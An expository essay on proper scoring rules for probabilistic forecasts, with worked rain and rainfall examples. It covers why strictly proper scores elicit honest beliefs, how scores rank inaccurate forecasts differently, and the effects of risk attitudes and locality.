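# Can honest predictive distributions be elicited independently of the scoring rule?

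## Scoring rules, honest reports and the meanings of loss-independence

A predictive distribution is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of an event, which a forecaster states before anyone knows the outcome. To forecast whether it will rain tomorrow, a forecaster needs to give only one number, because a 0.7 probability of rain implies a 0.3 probability of no rain. To forecast the amount of rain in millimetres, the forecaster has to spread probability over a range of values. Weather services, flood forecasters, epidemiologists and financial risk managers routinely issue such distributions.

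One day's weather cannot show whether a forecast of a 0.7 chance of rain was right, because both a wet day and a dry one are compatible with it. A scoring rule, or score, is a function S(P, y) that nevertheless assigns a loss to the forecast P when the outcome y occurs, so lower is better. (Part of the literature uses rewards instead and reverses every sign.) People can use the average loss over many occasions to compare forecasters or to pay them, and a statistician can fit a model by searching for the forecasts that make that average small.

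Forecasters usually know how they will be scored, and this can change what they report. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described this problem at the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters could choose forecasts for their likely scores, by "hedging" or "playing the system", because working out how different forecasts would score is often easier than predicting the weather. Brier also reported an older complaint, that the forecasts that do best under an arbitrary score may not be the most useful. Strictly proper scores, defined below, address the problem of hedging. They do not resolve the older complaint, because infinitely many scores are strictly proper and they rank inaccurate forecasts differently. How far anyone can obtain an honest predictive distribution without first choosing among these scores depends on what is supposed to stay the same when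 the score changes.

### One rain forecast under three scores

Take a forecaster who believes that rain has a probability of 0.7. Write y = 1 for rain and y = 0 for a dry day, and let p be the probability of rain that the forecaster reports, which may or may not be 0.7. Three candidate scores are:

- the Brier score, (p − y)²
- the log score, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred: −log p if it rains, −log(1 − p) if it stays dry
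- the absolute error, |p − y|

The forecaster does not know y and so can only compare expected scores. An expected score weights the loss on a wet day by 0.7 and the loss on a dry day by 0.3:

- Brier: 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²
- log: −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)
- absolute error: 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p

| Reported p | Expected Brier score | Expected log score (natural log) | Expected absolute error |
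|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.632 | 0.46 |
| **0.7** | **0.21** | **0.611** | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.639 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | **0.30** |

Under the Brier and log scores, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 does best to report 0.7. Under absolute error, each 0.1 added to the report lowers the expected error by 0.04, so the best report is 1, even though the forecaster gives a dry day a 0.3 chance. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses the same fault in the "linear score", which is the probability or density that the forecast gave to the outcome. For rain or no rain, this equals one minus the absolute error. The linear score is intuitively appealing, but it encourages forecasters to exaggerate the probability of whatever they already think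 most likely.

The same reasoning applies to any belief q, not only 0.7. If the forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the weather and does not depend on the report. The second term, called the regret or divergence, is the extra expected loss from reporting p instead of q. It is zero only when p equals q.

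Let S(P, Q) be the expected score of the report P when the outcome follows the distribution Q. A score is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so that no report does better on average than one's actual belief. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper. It is 0 if the outcome that the forecast made most likely occurs, and 1 otherwise. Our forecaster therefore expects the same loss, 0.3, from reporting 0.7, 0.51 or 0.99. The honest report is optimal, but so are many dishonest ones, and a client who receives the report 0.99 learns only that the forecaster thinks rain more likely than not.

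Multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, does not change any comparison between forecasts, so Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat scores that differ only in this way as equivalent. For example, Brier's original formula sums the squared differences over all the classes, both rain and no rain, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the score in the table. The Brier score and the log score are not equivalent in this sense, and both are in everyday use. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open evaluates its participants with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score.

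### Asking for a distribution and asking for one feature of it

Suppose now that the client wants to know how much rain will fall. The same forecaster assigns probability 0.3 to no rain, 0.4 to 5 mm and 0.3 to 20 mm. The client may ask for a single figure instead of the whole distribution. A functional is a single feature of a distribution, such as its mean, its median or a quantile. The client's choice of loss determines which functional a sensible forecaster will supply.

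If the loss is the squared distance between the figure and the rainfall, the best answer is the mean, 8 mm, with an expected loss of 66; answering 5 mm would raise it to 75. If the loss is the absolute distance, the best answer is the median, 5 mm, with an expected loss of 6 mm, against 7.2 mm for answering 8. The forecaster reports honestly from the same beliefs both times. The answers differ because the two clients asked different questions, although both may have thought they were asking for "the forecast".

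This also explains why absolute error failed in the table. Absolute error elicits the median, which for a yes-or-no event is just a yes or a no. A variable that equals 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise has median 1. Squared error elicits the mean, here 0.7, which is enough to determine the whole distribution of a yes-or-no event but not that of rainfall amounts. Suppose a forecaster must state a full distribution, but the loss is the squared distance from its mean to the outcome. Reporting the mean of 8 mm with certainty then gives the same expected loss as reporting the honest distribution, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. One published criterion for choosing among models adds the variance of the forecast as a penalty, and the score is then no longer proper. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the forecaster's best report under this criterion is a single point at the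 mean. In the example, the expected loss is 132 for the honest distribution and 66 for the false certainty.

Two strictly proper scores for amounts will recur. The log score carries over directly as −log p(y), where p is now the density of the forecast, that is, its probability per unit of rainfall. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, works with the cumulative distribution F(x), the probability that the forecast gives to an amount of x or less:

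CRPS(P, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{y ≤ x} jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed rainfall y. At each threshold x, the integrand is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question of whether the rainfall will be x or less, and the integral adds up these scores over all thresholds. If 5 mm falls, our forecaster's cumulative distribution differs from this term by 0.3 between 0 and 5 mm and again between 5 and 20 mm, so the score is 0.3² × 5 + 0.3² × 15 = 1.8 mm.

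An equivalent formula takes the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome, then subtracts half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, the subtracted part is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. The subtraction restores the incentive to report the full distribution. In the rainfall example, the full distribution has an expected CRPS of 4.2 mm, while the best single value, the median, has an expected CRPS of 6 mm. The CRPS is strictly proper only for forecasts with a finite mean.

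### How the theory developed

Brier's paper dealt with one score, and I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. In 1956 John McCarthy stated the idea of propriety in its present form and characterised all proper scores for finitely many outcomes. The word "proper" apparently comes from a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. In 1971 Leonard Savage made scores part of the foundations of subjective probability, and Hendrickson and Buehler's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* used convex analysis to extend McCarthy's result to densities. Most earlier work had dealt with discrete outcomes, but in 1976 Matheson and Winkler's *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* introduced the CRPS and developed whole families of scores for continuous quantities. Gneiting and Raftery then characterised proper scores for general outcome spaces in a 2005 report, which was published as a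 journal article in 2007 and became the standard reference.

McCarthy had a wider aim than truthful reporting. Looking back in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described a client who pays a weatherman for advice. The client must first get the weatherman to tell his actual subjective probabilities, and this puts a requirement on the payment rule. But the weatherman can also run experiments at his own expense, and the client would like him to run exactly those that the client would have chosen in his place. McCarthy's solution was, in effect, to sell the weatherman the client's business, together with a fair side bet on the weather. A payment of that kind depends on what the client stands to gain or lose from each action in each weather. So even in 1956 the rule that made a weatherman honest could be almost anything strictly proper, while the rule that made him gather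 the right information had to contain the client's own stakes. (The letter also admits that the mathematician Gleason had found an error in the paper for the case of exactly two weathers, which McCarthy, having lost interest, never fully understood.)

### Two senses of "honest"

McCarthy's two tasks correspond to an ambiguity in the phrase "honest forecast". It can mean that the report matches the forecaster's belief, or that the belief matches the world. In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), the meteorologist Allan Murphy used "consistency" for the agreement between forecasters' judgments and their forecasts, and "quality" for the agreement between forecasts and later observations. He added a third kind of goodness, "value", for the benefit people get from using forecasts to make decisions.

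Reports can be consistent with the forecaster's beliefs and still be of poor quality. Suppose that rain falls on only 40 per cent of the days on which our forecaster sincerely says 0.7. The forecaster expects an average Brier score of 0.21 but will actually receive 0.33, where a report of 0.4 would have received 0.24. The gap of 0.09 is the same regret as before, (0.7 − 0.4)², with the true frequency in place of the belief. More generally, propriety is a statement about incentives when Q is the forecaster's belief and about accuracy when Q is the true distribution. Propriety does not make a sincere forecaster well informed under either reading, though a steady run of bad scores gives the forecaster a reason to learn.

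Calibration and sharpness also describe the quality of a set of forecasts. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about seven in ten of the days with a forecast of 0.7. Judging calibration requires both the forecasts and the outcomes. Sharpness is the concentration of the predictive distributions, which for rain means how close the stated probabilities are to 0 or 1. It depends only on the forecasts, so very sharp forecasts can still be quite wrong.

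Gneiting and Raftery hold that forecasts should be as sharp as calibration allows. Brier's example of ten forecasts shows why calibration alone is not enough. It rained on three of the ten days, so a forecaster who had said 0.3 every day would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale. The actual forecasts, which distinguished one day from another, got a better score of 0.19.

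### What might be independent of the loss

Here, "loss-independent" means unchanged by the choice of strictly proper scoring rule. We can ask whether a report, a fitted model or a ranking is loss-independent, and the answer is different for each.

Forecasters will report their beliefs honestly under any strictly proper scoring rule if they already hold a definite belief, can report any distribution, and care only about their expected score. For example, a forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.7 will report 0.7 under the Brier score, the log score, or any other strictly proper score.

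When a model is fitted to data, there is no existing belief to report. The statistician chooses a family of distributions, indexed by a parameter θ, and picks the θ with the lowest average score on the observed outcomes. With the log score, this is maximum likelihood. If the family contains the true distribution and the data are unlimited, minimizing any strictly proper score recovers that distribution under standard regularity conditions. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different scores give different estimates when data are finite. If the family leaves out the true distribution, even unlimited data do not necessarily remove the difference, because the fitted model is then the member of the family with the smallest regret, and each score measures regret differently.

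The ranking of rival forecasts depends on the score even in the simplest setting. Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.7 every day, and compare a forecaster who always says 0.99 with one who always says 0.40. The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.294 against 0.300. The second has a much better expected log score, 0.795 against 1.389, because the log score heavily penalizes the first on every dry day for giving dry weather a probability of only 0.01. These are long-run averages, so a longer record would not make the two rankings agree. Both scores would rank a forecaster who said 0.7 above either rival, but in practice that forecaster is rarely among those being compared. Waghmare and Ziegel see no way to avoid this and conclude that whoever runs the comparison has to choose the score with the application in mind.

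## Why every strictly proper score draws out the same settled belief

A forecaster who believes that rain has probability 0.7 expects to score best by reporting 0.7 under both the Brier score and the log score, even though their formulas look very different. The McCarthy-Savage characterisation explains why, and it also shows how to construct every other score with this property. For a yes-or-no event, the argument uses only a curve and its tangent lines.

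### Building a score from a curve

Fix the report p and let the belief q vary. The expected score is

q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0)

and, plotted against q, this is a straight line. At q = 0 its height is the loss on a dry day, and at q = 1 it is the loss on a wet day. Each report has its own line, so choosing a report amounts to choosing a line, and a forecaster with belief q wants the one that is lowest at q.

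Let H(q) be the expected score of an honest report of q. If the score is proper, no other line passes below H(q) at q. So the line for the report p lies on or above the curve H everywhere and touches it at q = p. A curve with such a line at every point is concave, which means that it bends downwards like an arch, and the lines are its tangents. (Authors who write scores as rewards turn the picture upside down: their curve is convex and its tangents lie below it.)

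The same picture gives a recipe for making scores:

1. Draw any concave curve H over the probabilities from 0 to 1.
2. When the forecaster reports p, draw the tangent to the curve at p.
3. If it rains, charge the height of the tangent at the right-hand edge, q = 1. If it stays dry, charge its height at the left-hand edge, q = 0.

With H′(p) for the slope of the curve at p, the two losses are

S(p, 1) = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p) and S(p, 0) = H(p) − pH′(p).

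A forecaster who believes q and reports p expects a loss equal to the height of that tangent at q. The tangent is never below the curve, and an honest report lowers the expected loss to the curve's height at q, so the score is proper. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it only once and the score is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery prove a rigorous version of the theorem, which also shows that every proper score for a yes-or-no event can be built with this recipe, provided that its losses are finite except perhaps when an outcome occurs that the forecaster gave probability zero.

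For the Brier score the curve is H(q) = q(1 − q), with slope 1 − 2q. At p = 0.7 the height is 0.21 and the slope is −0.4. The tangent therefore falls to 0.21 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.09 at the right-hand edge and rises to 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.49 at the left-hand edge. These are (1 − 0.7)² and 0.7², the Brier losses on a wet and a dry day. For a general p,

S(p, 1) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(1 − 2p) = (1 − p)²
S(p, 0) = p(1 − p) − p(1 − 2p) = p².

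The log score comes from the Shannon entropy, H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), whose slope is log(1 − q) − log q. On a wet day the formula gives

S(p, 1) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p)[log(1 − p) − log p] = −log p,

and the same steps give −log(1 − p) for a dry day.

The faulty zero-one and absolute-error scores have the same lowest attainable expected loss, H(q) = min(q, 1 − q), whose graph is shaped like a tent. Under the zero-one score, the tangent at every belief above 0.5 is the same line, which runs along one side of the tent. This is why reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all had the same expected loss. Under absolute error, every report's line touches the tent at its peak, q = 0.5, but only the lines for the reports 0 and 1 touch it anywhere else. At q = 0.7, the line for the report 0.7 is at 0.42 and the tent is at 0.30, so the honest report has an expected loss 0.12 above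 the minimum.

An asymmetric concave curve also gives a strictly proper score, but one that treats wet and dry days differently. Gneiting and Raftery mention Robert Winkler's argument that symmetric scores do not always reward skill appropriately. With more than two outcomes, the curve becomes a surface and the tangents become planes, but the reasoning is the same. For the CRPS, H is the integral of F(x)(1 − F(x)) over all thresholds x. In the rainfall example, F is 0.3 between 0 and 5 mm and 0.7 between 5 and 20 mm, so H = 0.21 × 20 = 4.2 mm, which is the expected CRPS of the honest forecast.

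A forecaster with a settled belief q therefore has the same best report under every strictly concave curve. The curve's shape affects only how much worse other reports score in expectation.

### What a misreport costs

The regret from reporting p while believing q is the vertical gap, at q, between the tangent drawn at p and the curve. For the Brier score the gap is (p − q)². For the log score it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Consider two misreports, each wrong by 0.009:

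| Belief | Report | Brier regret | Log regret (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 0.5 | 0.509 | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |

A nat is the unit of the log score with natural logarithms. The Brier score gives the two errors the same penalty, while the log score gives the first a penalty about 87 times as large as the second. Rescaling the log score would change both penalties but not their ratio.

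The difference comes from the curvature of H. Near the honest report, the regret is approximately half the curvature times the squared error, and Waghmare and Ziegel use the same curvature to compare how scores behave close to the truth. The Brier curve has curvature 2 everywhere. The log curve has curvature 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at q = 0.5, about 101 at 0.01 and about 1,001 at 0.001. Because the log curve's curvature rises so steeply as q approaches zero, the approximation gives only 0.0041 nats for the first misreport, while the true regret is 0.0141.

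A 1989 theorem by Mark Schervish gives this curvature a practical meaning. Suppose each client protects against rain whenever the reported probability exceeds a threshold t, the cost of protection as a share of the damage it prevents. A client who protects needlessly wastes t, and one who fails to protect on a wet day loses 1 − t more than necessary. The score is the sum of these losses over all possible thresholds, weighted by the curvature at t. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives far more weight to those near 0 or 1. Reporting 0.001 instead of 0.01 misleads only clients whose thresholds lie between those two numbers, and the log score weights those clients heavily.

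None of this matters to a forecaster who already knows the right answer and can report it without effort, but it does matter when finding the answer takes work. Suppose a forecaster now at 0.01 could spend an evening on research that is equally likely to move the probability to 0.001 or 0.019. The expected benefit is the average regret of keeping the old report, which is 0.000081 under the Brier score and about 0.0050 nats under the log score. Research that would move a probability of 0.5 to 0.491 or 0.509 has the same benefit under the Brier score, but only 0.00016 nats under the log score. If one unit of score is worth $1,000, either evening's work is worth 8 cents under the Brier score. Under the log score, the research on the rare event is worth about $5 and the other research 16 cents.

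More generally, the LessWrong post *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* shows that if a client multiplies the log score by b, the expected gain from any piece of information is b times its mutual information with the event. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning the information lowers the event's entropy. Under the Brier score, the expected gain is the variance of the probability that the forecaster will hold after the research. Two forecasters who start with the same belief but are paid by different scores may therefore investigate different questions and honestly report different beliefs. McCarthy had this problem in mind when he built the client's own stakes into the payment.

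When reports must be rounded, the best report can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.004, but the form accepts only whole percentages. Under the Brier score, 0 is the better choice, with a regret of 0.000016 compared with 0.000036 for 0.01. Under the log score, a report of 0 has an infinite expected loss, so the forecaster should enter 0.01, with a regret of about 0.0024 nats. *Scoring Rules*, an online text on forecasting, notes that the log score's sensitivity at small probabilities may be good or bad, depending on what one wants to reward.

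### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee of an honest report rests on four conditions:

- The forecaster holds a definite probability distribution.
- The forecaster tries to minimise the expected score and has no other aim.
- The forecaster is risk-neutral in the score, so that only its average matters.
- The forecaster's belief is a permitted report, and it belongs to the class of distributions for which the score is proper.

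The last condition has caused trouble in practice. The log score for amounts assumes that the forecast has a density. A forecaster who gives probability 0.3 to no rain at all puts that probability on a single value, where an ordinary density does not exist. The opposite mismatch occurs when the forecast is a density but the recorded outcomes take only certain values, such as whole millimetres. A forecaster can then put a hundredth of the probability into a strip one millionth of a millimetre wide around a possible reading. If that reading occurs, the density there is 10,000 per millimetre and the log score is excellent, even if the forecaster knew nothing about the weather. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in a 2005 forecasting competition, the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge. Organisers can avoid it by scoring cumulative distributions, as the CRPS does, or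 by defining the log score on the possible readings alone.

Forecasters may also want something other than a good expected score. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2018), in *On proper scoring rules and cumulative prospect theory*, cite a study of forecasts by members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Members with permanent votes tended to forecast close to the previous consensus and those with rotating votes far from it, which suggests that both groups were considering their reputations. Prizes for the best score, sums of several incentives, and forecasts that influence the outcome can also break the condition.

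The assumption that a forecaster has a definite belief is stronger than it looks. Suppes, in *The Measurement of Belief*, observes that almost everyone who has thought about measuring beliefs feels uneasy about always asking for the next decimal of a probability. Suppose a forecaster will say only that the chance of rain is between 0 and 0.2. The forecaster has no single expected score to minimise and so needs a further principle, such as choosing the report whose largest possible regret is smallest. This principle gives 0.1 under the Brier score but about 0.076 under the log score. Strict propriety does not determine which report is honest, because the forecaster has no exact probability to reveal.

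Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) raise a related objection in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*. They write that propriety formally guarantees honest forecasting only in the rare case that the forecaster knows the distribution of the outcome with certainty. Taken literally, this is stricter than the theorem, which requires the forecaster to have a belief but does not require it to be true. Buchweitz and colleagues acknowledge the reading in terms of subjective probability, but reply that practical forecasts are rarely anyone's subjective probabilities and usually come from a model that its users know to be imperfect. Someone who settles on such a forecast can still ask "what if I am wrong?", and if errors in one direction are penalized more than errors in the other, they may benefit from reporting a different one.

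The answer depends on whether the report can express the forecaster's uncertainty about the distribution. Suppose that daily rainfall used to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 cm, and the forecaster now thinks the mean has either doubled or halved, with equal probability. The forecaster's full belief is an equal mixture of the two new distributions, and reporting this mixture is optimal under every proper score. But if the forecaster has to report a single exponential distribution, the best mean rises to 1.25 cm under the log score and about 1.14 cm under the CRPS, and falls to about 0.88 cm under the quadratic score, the version of the Brier score for densities. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the report moves in these directions for a forecaster who knows only that the shift is symmetric on a logarithmic scale and so cannot work out the mixture.

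A Bayesian would say that anyone who can ask "what if I am wrong?" should express that doubt as probabilities and include them in the forecast. The objection then applies only where this isn't possible, as with most forecasting models, which can express only some kinds of doubt, and with people who have no idea how large a shift to expect.

### Risk attitudes and decision weights

From here on, a higher score is better, as in the literature on risk attitudes. Suppose a client pays $100 minus 100 times the Brier score to a forecaster whose utility is the square root of the payment. This forecaster is risk-averse and will accept a lower expected payment to reduce risk, which a report nearer to 0.5 does by making the payments on wet and dry days more equal. If the forecaster believes the probability of rain is 0.7, the best report is about 0.653. Suppose the client instead uses the spherical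 score, which is also strictly proper, and pays $100 times the probability given to the actual outcome, divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the reported probability of rain. The best report is then about 0.638. A risk-neutral forecaster would report 0.7 in both cases. So when the forecaster is not risk-neutral, the report also depends on which strictly proper score the client uses.

In *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, Carvalho (2015) quotes Savage, who found the assumption of linear utility "not altogether unobjectionable" but presumably tolerable for moderate sums of money. Carvalho and colleagues, however, cite later evidence that people violate risk-neutrality even when the stakes are small. They accept the assumption more readily for computational agents, because these can be programmed to satisfy it.

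An outside stake in the weather creates a similar problem when the forecaster is risk-averse. A risk-averse farmer can use the forecast as insurance by shifting the report so that the larger payment arrives when the harvest fails. For a risk-neutral farmer, the value of the harvest adds an amount that depends only on the weather, so it does not affect the best report.

As a remedy, Winkler proposed in 1969 that a client who knows the forecaster's utility function pay the sum whose utility equals a proper score. For the square-root forecaster, this means squaring the proper reward before paying it. In an example from Carvalho, the forecaster's utility is the logarithm of money, so tailoring the log score means paying in proportion to the probability given to the outcome. This linear score makes that forecaster honest, although it encourages a risk-neutral forecaster to exaggerate.

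Another remedy does not require the client to know the forecaster's utility function. The client uses a proper score to set the forecaster's probability of winning a fixed prize. Since the forecaster either wins the prize or gets nothing, the curvature of utility no longer matters, and an honest report gives the best overall chance of winning. However, the forecaster must combine uncertainty about the weather and the draw into one overall chance.

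Tailoring the payment to utility is not enough if people also distort probabilities. In rank-dependent theories of choice, which include cumulative prospect theory, a person orders the possible payments from best to worst and multiplies their utilities by decision weights instead of probabilities. A weighting function W supplies these weights. For two positive payments, the better one gets weight W(probability of the better payment) and the other gets the rest. Experiments commonly find that people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted the form

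W(ρ) = ρ^γ / (ρ^γ + (1 − ρ)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

Carvalho proves that such a person, when paid by a score tailored to their utility, reports the decision weights. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.2. If scores are never negative, the dry day brings the better payment and gets the weight W(0.8) = 0.607, so the forecaster reports a 0.393 chance of rain. If scores are never positive, the weighting function for losses applies, and the reported chance of rain is 0.257. Subtracting a constant from every payment would not change the report of someone who maximises expected score, but here a constant large enough to turn gains into losses lowers the reported chance by 0.136.

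Carvalho and colleagues show that a client who knows W cannot always apply it backwards to recover the forecaster's belief, because several beliefs may lead to the same report. Take a score that treats wet and dry days symmetrically and never goes negative, and a forecaster who believes rain has probability 0.6. When the report is above 0.5, wet days bring the better payment and rain gets the weight W(0.6) = 0.474, which pulls the report below 0.5. Dry days then bring the better payment and get the weight W(0.4) = 0.370, so rain gets 0.630 and the report moves back up. The forecaster settles on exactly 0.5. With γ = 0.61, every belief between about 0.355 and 0.645 leads to this same report, so a report of 0.5 hardly narrows down the forecaster's belief. Carvalho and colleagues point out that with other scores the problem can arise around other probabilities.

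Their solution is to fix the order of the payments in advance. The client adds a bonus on dry days that is large enough to make any dry-day payment exceed any wet-day payment, whatever the forecaster reports. This property is called comonotonicity. The construction works for any score with bounded payments, which excludes the ordinary log score. Different beliefs now lead to different reports. To learn W, the client can first ask for reports on events with known probabilities, such as tosses of a biased coin, and then use those reports to translate reports about the weather back into beliefs.

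The correction depends on a theory of choice, and a client who corrects for the wrong theory will recover the wrong belief. Carvalho also applies a rival theory, the rank-affected multiplicative weights model, to the same belief of 0.2, and it predicts a report of 0.431. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) describes a wide gap between the theoretical literature on recovering subjective probabilities, which stresses the strong auxiliary assumptions its procedures need, and the equally large empirical literature.

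## The properties that scores reward and the ones that exclude each other

A forecaster with a settled belief has the same best report under every strictly proper score, so the choice among these scores depends on how they treat inaccurate forecasts. People have proposed many properties that a good score should have, and several of them exclude each other. Among other things, people have wanted a score to depend only on the probability given to what happened, to give credit for near misses, to penalize severely a forecast that called a real event impossible, and to keep one extreme observation from dominating an average score.

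### Locality

A local score depends only on the probability, or density, the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. The log score, −log p(y), is local, but the Brier score is not when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to a dry day, light rain and heavy rain, and the day is dry. The forecasts (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6, 0) have the same log score, but their Brier scores, summed over the three outcomes, are 0.54 and 0.72.

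Apart from a constant, the Brier score equals −2p(y) + Σp(x)². The first term on its own is a multiple of the linear score, which encourages forecasters to exaggerate. The sum runs over all outcomes and penalises concentrated forecasts, which removes the incentive. Two other strictly proper scores use similar ingredients:

- the spherical score, −p(y) / √(Σp(x)²)
- the density power score, −αp(y)^(α−1) + (α − 1)Σp(x)^α, for a chosen α greater than 1

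For continuous amounts, p is a density and integrals replace the sums. The density power score with α = 2 is the Brier score, or the quadratic score when p is a density. As α approaches 1, a rescaled version approaches the log score. *Proper local scoring rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2011) describes the general pattern, in which a function of p(y) needs a correction that depends on the whole forecast. For the log score this correction is constant, so we can drop it.

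José Bernardo proved in 1979 that the log score is the only proper score with this advantage, apart from versions of it changed in ways that never affect a comparison, such as multiplying by a positive constant. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) notes that the theorem requires more than two possible outcomes.

A short argument shows why, at least for smooth scores. Let s(p) be the loss when the outcome that occurs had probability p. A forecaster who believes (q₁, q₂, q₃) and reports (p₁, p₂, p₃) expects to lose

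q₁s(p₁) + q₂s(p₂) + q₃s(p₃).

Moving a small amount ε of reported probability from the second outcome to the first changes the expected score by about ε(q₁s′(p₁) − q₂s′(p₂)). If the honest report is the best one, this change must be zero when p equals q, so q₁s′(q₁) = q₂s′(q₂). The third outcome can absorb the leftover probability, so q₁ and q₂ can vary separately. The product x s′(x) must therefore equal the same constant, −c, for every x, so s′(x) = −c/x and s(x) = −c log x plus a constant.

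With two outcomes, q₂ is 1 − q₁, so the condition only links the slope at x to the slope at 1 − x. Many scores satisfy it, including the Brier score. Every score for a yes-or-no event such as rain is local, because the probability of rain determines the probability of no rain.

Parry and colleagues then loosened the definition. They allowed a score for a continuous quantity to use the density at the outcome and also its first m derivatives there, which describe the shape of the density very close to the outcome. New proper scores of this kind exist for every even m and for no odd m. The best known has m = 2 and comes from work by Aapo Hyvärinen in 2005. Writing ℓ for the logarithm of the forecast density, the Hyvärinen score is

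ℓ″(y) + ½ℓ′(y)².

Multiplying the density by a constant adds a constant to ℓ and does not change its derivatives. People can therefore compute the score without the normalising constant, the factor that makes a density integrate to 1. In complicated models this factor often takes too much computation to calculate. Parry and colleagues give the example of a normal quantity with unknown mean θ and variance 1, which an observer records with probability k(x) when its value is x. Maximum likelihood requires an integral involving k, which usually has no closed form. Minimising the Hyvärinen score gives an explicit estimate of θ, the average of x − κ′(x) over the recorded values, where κ is the logarithm of k.

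These scores are proper only for densities that behave suitably at the edges of their range, as *Generalised Score Matching on Convex Domains* (2026) emphasises. Rainfall, for example, cannot fall below zero. An exponential forecast with mean m has log density ℓ(y) = −y/m − log m, so its Hyvärinen score is 1/(2m²) whatever the rainfall. A forecaster restricted to exponential distributions would therefore do best to announce the largest mean allowed. Propriety fails because its proof requires a boundary term at zero to vanish, and the exponential density is highest there.

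Werner Ehm and Tilmann Gneiting studied the case m = 2 in more detail in *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011). In *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011), Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry treated discrete outcomes, where there are no derivatives, by letting the score depend on the probabilities of the observed outcome and its designated neighbours.

### Distance between outcomes

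Dry, light rain and heavy rain have a natural order, so on a dry day a forecast of light rain is closer than a forecast of heavy rain. The log and Brier scores don't use this order. The ranked probability score does, through cumulative probabilities. It equals Σ(F_j − O_j)², where F_j is the total probability that the forecast gives to the first j outcomes, and O_j is 1 if the actual outcome is among them and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is its counterpart for continuous amounts.

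Suppose forecast A is (0.4, 0.6, 0), forecast B is (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the day stays dry. The cumulative probabilities are (0.4, 1, 1) for A, (0.5, 0.5, 1) for B, and (1, 1, 1) for the outcome. The ranked probability score is therefore 0.6² = 0.36 for A and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 for B.

| Score | A: (0.4, 0.6, 0) | B: (0.5, 0, 0.5) | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.916 | 0.693 | B |
| Brier | 0.72 | 0.50 | B |
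| Spherical | −0.555 | −0.707 | B |
| Ranked probability | 0.36 | 0.50 | A |
| Ranked logarithmic | 0.916 | 1.386 | A |

The ranked logarithmic score in the last row adds up the log scores for the same cumulative yes-or-no questions. B had more probability on the outcome that occurred, while A had the rest of its probability on nearby outcomes.

Both kinds of score still reward honesty. If the forecaster believes A, the expected ranked probability score is 0.50 for reporting B and 0.24 for reporting A. The expected log score of reporting B is infinite, because B assigns light rain zero probability. A forecaster who believes B likewise does better by reporting B under either score.

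No score can be both local and distance-sensitive. Compare A, which is (0.4, 0.6, 0), with (0.4, 0, 0.6) on a dry day. Both forecasts gave the outcome probability 0.4, so any local score must give them the same loss. A distance-sensitive score must give A the smaller loss, as the ranked probability score does, with 0.36 for A and 0.72 for the other forecast. The Hyvärinen score is not distance-sensitive either, since it uses only the density immediately around the outcome.

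scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation of a software package, remarks that people often call all non-local scores distance-sensitive. This usage is too broad. The Brier and spherical scores also give (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6) equal losses on a dry day, so they are neither local nor distance-sensitive.

Putting distance into a score can also destroy propriety. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) considers forecasts of which node in a network is the right one, and shows that the average distance from the forecast to the correct node is not a proper score. Like the absolute error for rain, it rewards forecasters for putting all their probability on one central point. The energy score avoids this by subtracting half the forecast's own average spread, as the CRPS does:

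E‖X − y‖^β − ½E‖X − X′‖^β, with β between 0 and 2.

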